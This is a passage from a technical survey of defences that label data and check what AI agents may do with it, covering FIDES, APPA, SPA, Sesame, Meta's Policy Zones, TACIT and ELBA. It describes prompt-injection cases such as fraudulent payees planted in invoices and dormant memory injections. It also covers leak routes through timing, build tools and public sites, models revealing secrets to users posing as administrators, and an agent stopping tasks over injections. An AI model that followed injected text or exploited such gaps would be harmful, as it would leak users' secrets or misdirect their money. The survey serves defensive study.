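The tested policy was also too weak to enforce the payee rule. For payments, it checked only whether the model had decided to pay in a trusted context and ignored the labels of the arguments. A quarantined model could have copied a fraudulent account number from an invoice into a variable, and the payment would have gone through. To prevent this, the policy must require the payee to be trusted too. FIDES supports this, but the AgentDojo figures don't show how much it would reduce performance. The tests also left out the restricted answer types, which Costa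 and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of the tasks.

According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES is now an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. It hides untrusted results by default. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public. If the payment agent's email tool were unlabelled, the framework would treat every invoice as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

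### Planning for fewer approvals

When a policy blocks a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it. But *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users accept about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as they receive more of them. If the system can use labels to show that most calls are safe, it can ask for approval less often, which gives the user more reason to read each request.

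*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES to reduce these requests. The planner in FIDES doesn't receive the policies and often proposes calls that violate them. Prudentia's planner receives the policy for each tool and the label of its own context. It is also instructed to explain, before opening a variable, why it needs to and which calls it plans to make next.

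Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. Reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, so the user must approve all ten calls unless they endorse the email first, which takes only one request. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email, the agent can make all the calls that follow without asking. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether sharing private data is right depends too much on the situation.

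They compared the agents on AgentDojo without attacks. The basic agent asked for approval before every consequential call, and the other two asked only when a call failed its policy check. The table shows the number of approval requests across all the tasks each agent completed, and the share of tasks it completed without any requests.

| Agent | GPT-4o, approvals | GPT-4o, completed without approval | GPT-5, approvals | GPT-5, completed without approval |
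|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.4 | 28.0% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth of the approvals that FIDES needed and completed slightly more tasks overall, 80.0% against 78.9%. With GPT-4o it did worse than FIDES on both measures in the table, so the method depends on a model that can take the rules into account when planning. Prudentia also uses more text, which raised the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o from 1.5 to 3.9 cents.

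On WASP, a test in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent can do without reading what strangers have written, so the test conditions favoured hiding that text.

### Recovery after a blocked call

Sometimes the agent has already read the untrusted text when it finds that it needs to do something consequential. Reading more can't help. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted or has too few permitted readers, no further reading can make it pass, since labels only become more restrictive. Their system responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways forward:

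- complete a missing step, such as logging a legal clearance before sending a contract
- obtain a ruling on the call from a person, a fixed rule or another model
- pass the data through a trusted program, for example one that removes names
- do the risky reading in a separate branch

A ruling covers one exact call and leaves the context's label unchanged. An endorsement in Prudentia is broader because it applies to everything the agent later does with the data.

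A branch is a temporary copy of the agent. It starts with the same context and the same label, because a less restrictive label would let the agent pass on secrets it had already read. Suppose a support agent has to read a public web page and then update an internal database. The agent first fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component from a list. The branch reads the page, returns those three values and is deleted, along with everything else it read. The values can still be false, and the firm must decide in advance whether to treat them as trusted. Deleting the branch also doesn't undo any actions it took in the outside world.

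APPA also fixes a weakness in checks that look only at the agent's current label. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The context is clean before the call, so such a check passes. APPA instead checks the label the context would have after the ledger is read, so it blocks the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 24 existing security tasks and 20 office scenarios of their own, using three models from 2026. They did not use AgentDojo, partly because its attacks no longer work on current models. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of the injected instructions in 160 trials. Across 1,320 trials, no attack succeeded against APPA, which completed 64 to 77% of the security tasks and 87 to 91% of the office scenarios.

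Two versions of FIDES completed only 36 to 46% of the office scenarios, and 26 to 35% of the attacks on them succeeded. This is a poor comparison of FIDES and APPA, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out rules that the scenarios tested, such as those on exact recipients and the order of steps. They tested recovery better by removing parts of APPA while keeping its policy. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of the office scenarios, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the ability to carry out the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of the three versions, so recovery made the agent more useful without making it less safe.

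### Labels that persist

An agent with a memory can carry an attack from one day to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent saved the number without its label, nothing shows that the number came from an untrusted invoice.

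SPA stores three things for each result: the value, its label and a description of what it is. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description, which is enough to choose the right invoice. When SPA carries out the plan, it fetches the value along with its label from Monday. The planner finishes its plan before any tool runs, as in CaMeL, where a trusted model turns the user's request into code. A program then follows the labels through the plan and rejects the plan if any step breaks a policy.

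A complete plan also lets SPA track some of the flows that explicit secrecy leaves out. If a step sits inside a condition, its label includes the label of the condition. For a step that uses the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the label is

pc ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ),

where pc, short for "program counter", is the label of the decisions that led to the step. In a plan that says "if the email asks for a meeting, create an event", creating the event is an untrusted action even if every detail of the event is trusted. The merger example would fail in the same way, provided that the website tool accepts only public inputs.

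Girrens and Wang measured the effect of this strictness by testing SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. On AgentDojo, the flow checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because plans used untrusted results in tools that required trusted input. SPA has no endorsement that could permit such a use. The checks also reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, so the checks had few left to stop.

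To test memory, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests. SPA completed 35.3% of these tasks with the checks on and 62.5% without them. When an earlier request had saved a result that a later one needed, the agent found it 89.9% of the time, so hiding the memory's contents from the planner did little to impair the agent's use of them. The attacks came from the ordinary AgentDojo set, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these hardly test an injection designed to lie dormant.

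Files need labels for the same reason memories do. Flowsh extends the method of FIDES to the shell, the command line through which coding agents run programs. A shell command is hard to check beforehand because it may start other programs and open files that its text doesn't mention, so Flowsh runs the command in an isolated sandbox and tracks which files it reads and which servers it contacts. It combines their labels as the command runs and checks each network request before allowing it. It holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows or the user approves. Each changed file keeps its label, so a later session that opens the file inherits the restrictions.

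Kim, Trampert and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that had to request approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

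Kim, Trampert and colleagues also ran 19 attack cases in which the agent could not ask anyone for approval. They assumed that every injection worked and let the attacker control the model's output from then on, but no attack succeeded. This is better evidence that the labels work than zero successful attacks on AgentDojo, where a current model may ignore the injection even without labels.

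## Sesame and Policy Zones, which bind personal data to its permitted uses

Labels can also stop an organisation's own programmers from misusing data, even when nobody is attacking. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and use it only for those purposes, a principle called purpose limitation. *Practical Privacy via New Systems and Abstractions* (Dak Albab, 2025) gives the example of an application that collects phone numbers only for two-factor login and so may not use them for anything else.

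Organisations often break such rules by oversight. Dak Albab, Agvanian and colleagues (2024) cite a €405 million fine against Instagram for disclosing children's email addresses and phone numbers. Instagram had the right internal policy, but its developers had overlooked children with business accounts, whose contact details were public. Sesame, the web application framework the researchers built at Brown University, is meant to catch mistakes like this. Its design assumes that developers are honest, so it isn't meant to stop one who deliberately steals data. Meta uses Policy Zones for a similar purpose across its own systems.

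### Containers that carry a policy

Sesame wraps personal data in a policy container, a type in the programming language Rust that holds both the data and a policy. The data inside is private, so code that tries to read it directly won't compile. Code can still store the container in a list or pass it between functions, and most of an application's code does only that.

The policy is a small program that takes a description of the data's destination, called the context, and returns yes or no. In a homework system, for example, the policy on a student's answer can let only the student, the instructor and the discussion leaders for that lecture see it, and it looks up the discussion leaders in the database. Sesame runs the policy when data is about to leave the application, such as on a web page. If code combines data from several containers, the result carries all their policies and may leave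 only if every policy allows it. This has the same effect as joining labels in FIDES, but a policy can also look up facts such as whether a user has given consent.

Code that has to work on the data itself goes into a privacy region, a short function that receives the opened data. Sesame puts whatever the function returns into a new container with the policies of everything that went in. The function could still leak data while it runs, for example by writing it to a log file, so Sesame offers three treatments:

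- **Automatic analysis.** A program called Scrutinizer traces the data through the function and everything the function calls. If it can establish that nothing escapes, the function runs normally.
- **Sandbox.** Scrutinizer rejects any code it can't fully follow, including some harmless code. The developer can run such code in an isolated area of memory, with no access to files or the network.
- **Review and signature.** Some code has to send data out in a way that Sesame's own libraries don't support. Sesame runs the policy first, and a person must have reviewed and signed the code.

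The reviewer doesn't need to know the policy. If the code sends an email, Sesame has already checked that the address in the context may receive the data. The reviewer only confirms that the code sends the data to that address and nowhere else. The signature covers the code and the exact versions of the libraries it uses. If either changes, Sesame rejects the next release until somebody reviews the code again.

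### One student's homework

Dak Albab and colleagues tested Sesame on WebSubmit, a homework system to which they added a model that predicts grades. Suppose a student, Ana, agrees to model training when she signs up and then submits an answer. Sesame's web library delivers the answer in a container, and its database library stores it, so neither step needs a privacy region.

WebSubmit then emails Ana a receipt that contains her answer. Scrutinizer can verify the code that composes the message, because it only joins two pieces of text. The code that sends the message uses an outside email library, so a person has to review and sign it.

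Later the instructor grades the answer. Whenever the application reads the grade from the database, the grade arrives in a container. The container's policy lets Ana and the instructor see the grade, and allows it to be used for model training only if Ana has consented. To show Ana her grade, the application passes the container to Sesame's web library, which checks the policy and displays the page.

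Training is harder to analyse. WebSubmit fits a linear regression, a simple statistical model, to the grades of all consenting students. The library it uses handles memory directly for speed, so Scrutinizer rejects it and the training runs in a sandbox. Running the sandbox triggers no policy check, because no data leaves the application at that point. If the training code wrongly included a student who had refused consent, Sesame could catch the mistake only when the model or one of its predictions was about to leave its container.

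Dak Albab points out that the grading code may also send each new grade to the model as soon as the instructor enters it. A programmer who enforces consent by hand will probably remember to check it in the retraining code, whose only purpose is to retrain the model, but could easily forget to in the grading code. With Sesame, the policy stays attached to the grade in both cases.

### Review effort and slowdown

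Dak Albab and colleagues applied Sesame to WebSubmit and three other applications: Portfolio, an admissions system for Czech high schools; Voltron, in which students edit code together; and YouChat, a chat program.

| Application | Lines of code | Regions needing review | Share of code to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 1,100 | 0 | none |
| Voltron | 1,200 | 2 | under 1% |
| WebSubmit | 2,200 | 2 | 1.5% |
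| Portfolio | 6,700 | 20 | 5.0% |

These shares leave out external libraries, which reviewers may also have to examine. Six of Portfolio's 20 regions leaked nothing and needed review only because Scrutinizer couldn't analyse their encryption library and the sandbox couldn't run it. Across the four applications, Scrutinizer accepted 66 of 80 harmless regions and rejected all 18 regions that leaked.

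Moving Portfolio to Sesame took 30 hours of work, mostly spent changing function definitions where the compiler reported errors. Sesame's designers did this work themselves, so another team would probably need longer.

The slowdown depended mainly on whether a request used a sandbox. Those that didn't took 1 to 10% longer than before. With a sandbox, registering a user took 10% longer and updating a candidate's details took 25% longer. Retraining the grade model took 55% longer, mostly because Sesame had to copy all the grades into the sandbox. An application can usually tolerate slow retraining, since nobody is waiting for a page to load.

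Sesame relies on its policies being correct, and a policy can be wrong. One policy in WebSubmit releases an average grade only if the average covers at least *k* different students. Without this minimum, the average for remote students in a class with only one would be that student's own grade. Dak Albab had to change the database query to count the students in each group, and notes that counting answers instead would have broken the rule, because one student with ten answers would have counted as ten students.

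### Policy Zones at Meta

This account of Policy Zones relies on Meta's own engineering posts and its engineers' talks. Meta (2025) says it used to keep data for different purposes in separate datasets, each with its own access list, which required frequent audits. Policy Zones instead attaches labels to the data and lets it share one warehouse.

Meta, for example, uses the delivery times of messages to detect abuse. A programmer attaches the label `MESSAGING_DATA` to the code that logs these times, and a central configuration lists the purposes the label allows. Anything computed from the data must be under restrictions at least as strict. When a query counts the messages each user sends per day, a program works out which tables the query reads and writes, and a service checks the tables' labels and the query's purpose. If the output table doesn't also carry `MESSAGING_DATA`, the service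 blocks the query.

Most jobs in the warehouse are written in SQL, a database language, so a program can easily identify their inputs and outputs. Code in general-purpose languages is harder to trace. Meta tracks data through some of this code by matching what a job reads with what it writes, and still keeps data separate for the rest.

A new rule could break thousands of existing jobs, so Meta doesn't enforce it immediately. The rule starts in a logging mode, which reports forbidden flows but lets them continue (Meta, 2024). Engineers then deal with each flow in one of three ways. If the use is allowed, they label the destination. If it isn't, they block the flow. If the restricted data never reaches the destination, they record an exception, which Meta calls a reclassification. Once they have dealt with every flow, they switch the rule to enforcement. Until then, some of the misuse Meta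 has detected can continue.

Meta also uses reclassification to limit label creep, the spread of labels to data that doesn't need them. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep among the design's main difficulties. Without reclassification, a job that accidentally reads one restricted table would make all its output restricted, much as one email makes an agent's whole context untrusted. Meta first tried to avoid exceptions by writing very detailed rules, but engineers couldn't work out why the system had blocked them. It now uses simple labels and handles the subtleties as reclassifications, some of which need expert review. This made the rules easier to understand, but much of the protection now depends on whether the exceptions are right.

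Meta says it took years to connect Policy Zones to its main systems, and that a single complex requirement can occupy hundreds or thousands of engineers. Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, describes three early approaches that Meta had to redesign: passing policies automatically from service to service, using one policy for every privacy requirement, and checking all access to a data store at a single point. Meta also reports that it made the checks ten times more efficient and that its tools cut engineering work "by orders of magnitude". It doesn't give the hours behind that comparison, the remaining slowdown, or how often Policy Zones blocks legitimate work, so readers can't compare Policy Zones with Sesame on these measures.

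The system now also covers generative AI products. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) uses the example of the company's AI glasses, whose wearers can ask an assistant about what they see. Meta traces the data from these conversations through its web servers and warehouse into training jobs and the models they produce. A training job that uses the protected data may start only if all its datasets permit the job's purpose.

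### Deciding which data needs a label

All of this depends on labelling the right data. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field named `age`, which may hold a person's age or how many seconds a computer should keep a temporary file. A missed label leaves personal data unprotected, and an unnecessary one can restrict a chain of harmless jobs.

Fixed rules settle about 85% of Meta's cases. A language model classifies the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous, using roughly 400 times as much computing power. Meta gives the model evidence such as the code that uses the field and where its data came from, but withholds any existing privacy label because the model could copy it. People review cases where the model's confidence is low or a mistake would be especially serious. When a pattern proves stable, Meta turns it into a fixed rule, and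 a person must approve any rule that could weaken protection.

The language model is therefore part of the trusted computing base for some labels, even though an ordinary program enforces them. Its overall accuracy doesn't measure the risk well. Meta found that one classifier had high accuracy because it labeled almost everything non-sensitive, but missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. The share of sensitive data that a classifier finds is more useful, but Meta doesn't publish it.

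### Labels on a trained model's outputs

When a model is trained on personal data, it is unclear what label its outputs should carry. The cautious answer is to treat the model as data computed from all its training data. Policy Zones does this for the model itself, so a spam filter trained on `MESSAGING_DATA` carries that label. By the same rule, the filter's classification of each message should carry the label as well. This causes little trouble because the filter has one purpose, which the label allows.

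Purpose limits can become too restrictive for a model with many sources and many uses. Suppose a company trains one model on three datasets. The first permits spam filtering and security, the second permits security and advertising, and the third permits only advertising. The model may be used only for purposes that all three permit, and there are none. If the datasets did share one purpose, all the model's output would be restricted to it, even text unrelated to personal data, such as a recipe. Meta records the input, the response and which model answered for each request from the glasses, but doesn't state what label the response gets.

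Text in a model's context raises the same difficulty, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls an open problem. The paper suggests estimating how much information each output contains about each input. Training data is probably harder, because a model learns from far more examples than it reads in one request.

Under Sesame's cautious default rule, each WebSubmit prediction would carry the policy of every student whose grades trained the model. Dak Albab and colleagues don't specify whether WebSubmit keeps those policies on the predictions it releases. If it does, and the policies look up consent each time they are checked, WebSubmit would have to stop showing predictions to other students once Ana withdrew her consent, until it had retrained the model without her grades. If the policies instead store her consent when the application reads the grade, WebSubmit could keep using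 the old model after she withdrew. Dak Albab and colleagues describe both ways of writing a policy.

Access rights raise a similar problem. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) labels each training item with the users who may see it, and accounts for users gaining or losing access later. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) proposes dividing the training data into domains and building the model in modules, so that each answer depends only on the domains the person asking may access. Each output could then have a narrower label, but the developer has to choose the domains before training.

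The other option is to remove the label deliberately, which Meta allows for some data after a differentially private transformation. This adds enough randomness that the result barely depends on any one person, so it is hard to learn about Ana from the model's outputs. The company may still not have been allowed to train the model on her data, because purpose limitation restricts how data is used even when the result reveals nothing about her.

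## TACIT, where a compiler checks what agent-written code may touch

Sesame uses a compiler to check code that an organisation's own programmers write. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to code that an agent writes as it works. The paper's system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), comes from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

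With TACIT, the agent writes a short program in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, and submits it in a single tool call instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT compiles the program before running it. If the compiler finds an error, nothing runs, and the agent gets the error message so that it can correct the program and try again.

The agent can be an existing product such as Claude Code. Such products have their own tools for files, the command line and the web, which let the agent bypass the compiler. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, therefore recommends switching these tools off.

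### Capture sets and pure functions

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value in a program, such as an object that lets code write to one file. Code that has no reference to the object can't write to the file. Older capability languages enforce this only while the program runs. Scala's capture checking also records, in the type of each value, which capabilities the value can reach, so the compiler can check them in advance. This record is the value's capture set, which Scala writes in braces. Suppose that `f` is a file:

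```scala
val save: String ->{f} Unit   = s => f.write(s)
val tidy: String -> String    = s => s.trim
```

Both functions take text (a `String`). The first writes it to the file, as the capture set `{f}` in its type shows. The second returns the text with spaces removed from both ends. Its arrow has no braces, so its capture set is empty and the function is pure. A pure function can't write to a file, send a network request or do anything else that requires a capability.

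The compiler works out each function's capture set from its code and compares it with the type the surrounding program expects. A programmer can therefore require a pure function in one place and let the rest of the program write files. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, and TACIT depends on it to protect secrets.

### Secrets that the agent can process but not read

Suppose a coding agent works in a project directory that also contains passwords and API keys, and its model runs on another company's servers. The agent has to read files and send text to its model. A sandbox that permits both can't stop the agent from reading a key and sending it to the model, since each step is allowed.

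TACIT puts the contents of protected files in a wrapper called `Classified`, whose main function is `map`:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here `T` is the type of the hidden value. The agent's program can't take the value out. It can only give `map` a function, which `map` applies to the hidden value before wrapping the result again. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that the function must be pure. If `secret` holds a classified piece of text, the compiler accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

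```scala
secret.map { s => s.trim }
secret.map { s => f.write(s); s }
```

The function in the second line uses `f`, so its type is `String ->{f} String`. The compiler rejects it because `map` requires `String -> String`. Printing also needs a capability, so trying to print the secret inside `map` fails in the same way. FIDES would check a label when the agent tried to write the file, whereas here the compiler prevents the write before the program starts, whatever the file contains.

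The user may still need to see classified values, so TACIT has two output channels, one to the agent and one to the user's terminal. When a program prints a classified value outside `map`, the agent receives only `Classified(****)` and the user sees the real text.

A pure function can trim a contract or count its words, but summarising it requires a language model. TACIT provides a function, `chat`, that sends classified text to a second model, which the firm trusts and can run on its own computers. The reply is also classified, so the agent can have a contract summarised and show the summary to the user without reading the contract or the summary. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)`, and only the user sees the answer.

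This is the Dual LLM pattern with the compiler enforcing the separation. But the compiler can't check that the trusted model retains nothing from one text to the next, so whoever runs that model has to ensure it.

A secret can also leak through timing. A pure function could run for a long time if the first bit of a key is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. The agent could infer the bit from the delay, and if it could measure delays reliably, it would need 128 calls to read a 128-bit key. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing leaks from their guarantee.

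The wrapper also doesn't stop an agent from damaging protected files. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation from October, `Classified` protects confidentiality but not integrity. A program can wrap any text and write it over a protected file, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer. The operator can forbid such writes, but TACIT allows them by default.

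The October version can also send classified text to approved websites. If one of them lets anyone publish, as GitHub does, a hijacked agent could post a key on a public page and then read the page as ordinary text. The firm therefore has to choose approved sites as carefully as it chooses which files to protect.

### File access that ends with its block

To use files, the agent's program asks for a capability to one directory and receives it for the length of a block of code. This program tries to keep the capability for longer:

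```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
```

The block returns a function that would read the file after the capability `fs` has expired. The function's capture set contains `fs`, but `fs` has no meaning outside the block, so the result has no valid type and the compiler rejects the program. If the block read the file itself and returned the text, the program would compile, because ordinary text holds no capability. In the experiments, an agent broke this rule by trying to return a list of file handles from a block.

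The types limit how long the agent can access a directory, but not which directory it may request, since the agent's own program names it. An ordinary run-time check keeps the program inside that directory. In the October version, the operator can also list the directories, websites and commands that the agent may request. These lists are ordinary policy checks, and a list that is too broad weakens the protection even if the compiler works perfectly.

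Commands are the weakest point because an external program runs outside Scala, where the compiler can't check what it does. Odersky and colleagues suggest allowing only specific safe commands and give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files and run `sbt` can run any code. The researchers also recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical, and a firm that allows build tools will need one. The operating system then has to confine the program, for example with capabilities that its kernel enforces.

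### Safe mode and the trusted components

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat capture checking. A type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type, so a cast could make the compiler accept a function that writes files as a pure one. Reflection, which looks up code by name while the program runs, can also reach functions the compiler never checked.

Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language without these features. In safe mode, a program can call a library only if the library was itself compiled in safe mode or if a programmer has marked it `@assumeSafe`. For example, the agent's program can call a mail library that asks the user to confirm each email, but not the unrestricted mail function underneath it. The compiler doesn't check whether an `@assumeSafe` library is safe, so a carelessly written one can let the agent's program get around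 the restrictions.

Safe mode allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, even though a program could leak a secret by putting it in an error message. Tracking every possible exception in the types would be impractical because nearly any code can divide by zero or run out of memory. Instead, the harness has to catch exceptions at run time and hide any that might contain classified text.

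In March, TACIT searched the agent's code for forbidden text patterns, which catches only the tricks someone has thought to list. It did not yet use the compiler's safe mode. The October version keeps the search and also turns on safe mode by default.

TACIT's guarantee depends on these components:

- the Scala compiler, including capture checking and safe mode
- the software that runs the compiled program
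- TACIT's library, about 1,000 lines of Scala through which the agent reaches files, commands and the network
- the Scala functions that connect each application's own tools
- the second model, if the agent uses it for classified text

A careful reviewer can read 1,000 lines, but the compiler is far larger. Machine-checked proofs cover the basic theory of capture checking. Odersky and colleagues note that nobody has yet extended these proofs to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees, and a proof about the theory would not rule out a bug in the compiler. Capture checking is still experimental. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* calls it "quite mature" and expects it to become stable soon, but TACIT currently depends on nightly builds of the compiler, whose behaviour can change.

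### A leak test with and without the types

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a sample software project with a database, confidential documents and a directory of API keys. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some involving the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. They ran each task once with each of ten injections, for 120 trials. The injections included notes in the code, fake error messages that asked for credentials, and Scala code ready to run. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as somebody entitled to them, such as an administrator.

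Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output. The table also shows how often the agent completed the ordinary tasks correctly during the 120 injection trials.

| Model | Secure, with types | Secure, without types | Tasks completed, with types | Tasks completed, without types |
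|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the types, Sonnet resisted every injection but gave up secrets in two of the 11 trials with a dishonest user. MiniMax leaked in three injection trials and eight of the 11 dishonest-user trials. The evidence for the types comes mainly from these 13 leaks, since in the other trials the models kept the secrets even without protection. Further evidence comes from error messages showing that the compiler rejected two programs in which agents tried, from inside `map`, to print a GitHub key and to write classified text to a file. None of the attacks involved timing or searching for a compiler bug.

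Sonnet completed more tasks with the types than without them. Odersky and colleagues suggest this may be an artefact of the test, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

### AgentDojo and the limits of a pure function

Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo's four settings to compare TACIT with other defences. They wrapped most of the text that strangers could have written, such as emails, files and hotel reviews, in `Classified`, so the wrapper kept injections from reaching the agent as well as secrets from leaking.

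One of about 1,900 attack trials succeeded under AgentDojo's scoring. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but it also quoted the user an injected review recommending another hotel, and that mention counted as a success for the attack. The table compares TACIT's share of tasks completed with the published results for CaMeL, which also keeps untrusted text away from its planner.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
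|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable. That is fair for Gemini, except on the travel tasks, where CaMeL almost completely failed. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT scored 21 points lower than CaMeL on Slack tasks and 29 points lower on office work.

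The banking version also shows that the guarantee depends on the functions that connect the tools. Its `sendMoney` function takes the recipient as plain text and requires no capability, so the compiler apparently treats it as harmless. The agent's instructions state that actions inside `map` take effect immediately. A program could therefore pay whatever account number a hidden invoice contained, which would break the payee rule. If `sendMoney` required a capability, the compiler would reject that program, but also legitimate programs that pay a bill from a file.

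VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction*, by a software consultancy, warns that classifying too much would likewise make an agent much less useful.

### Whether models can write the code

There is much less public Scala code than Python code, and even less that uses capture checking, so models have had few examples to learn from. Odersky and colleagues tested whether this matters using the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the customer service simulation. They ran each task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times with Scala programs.

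| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The agents did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with Scala. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the types, which show the model what each tool returns, and to the compiler's error messages. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs failed to compile at first, and the agent usually fixed these in one or two attempts. The errors were often mundane, such as writing a price with one dollar sign instead of two in a Scala text template, where a single dollar sign marks a variable. Compiling a program took less than a second, far less time than the model took to write it.

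MiniMax fixed 41.7% of the 300 real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite when using TACIT and 43.3% when using ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs. Agents usually work on such bugs through the command line, which TACIT's library imitates less naturally.

Later work from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It lets the model write more of the agent itself. A program can contain a call such as `agent[Int]("count the late orders")`, where `Int` means the result must be a whole number. When the program reaches this call, the model writes code to fill it in. The compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there, so the code can use only the data and tools available at that point. The new code can contain more `agent` calls, under the same or tighter limits.

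Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on all four sets of τ²-Bench tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for the retail tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, the rejection rate was 3.2% on retail tasks and 89% on telecom tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is partly because training data contains little Scala. A rejected program does no harm, but an agent can't finish its task if its programs keep failing. TACIT's good results probably depend on keeping the programs short and repetitive, so a firm should measure the rejection rate on its own tasks.

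LACUNA was also slightly less secure on AgentDojo, where 8 of about 1,900 attacks succeeded. According to Zhao and colleagues, the compiler can't block an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability that the task needs. The developer has to keep each grant narrow, because the type system only enforces the limits the developer sets.

### Types that track where data came from

The payee rule is about integrity, which `Classified` doesn't protect. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the agent writes Haskell, a language whose types show what effects a program can have. One ELBA agent compiles bibliographies and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP gives it the type `Trusted`, and the function that writes the bibliography accepts only that type. The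 agent's program can sort and filter the entries but can't create a `Trusted` entry itself, so it can't add an invented paper to the bibliography.

The payment agent's `pay` function could refuse an account number from an email in the same way. Stopping an email from influencing the choice between genuine payees still requires labels. ELBA gets these from LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs, so ELBA combines compiler checks with run-time checks.

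Zhou and colleagues first tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models, all of which resisted every attack even without the policies. They then simulated the worst case. Whenever part of the agent read an injection, the harness replaced that part's instructions with the attacker's text. Without the policies, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies, none succeeded in 735 trials per model. AgentDojo had scored 29 runs as successes, but the researchers reviewed them and found the scores were wrong. Like the Flowsh test, this simulation provides stronger evidence than an ordinary AgentDojo result. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

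A firm that adopts TACIT or ELBA has to connect its tools to an unfamiliar language. With TACIT, this took a few hundred lines of Scala for each of the two τ²-Bench settings. *ETAS* (2026) proposes a new language for agent systems, which limits what each part may do and checks the order of its actions.

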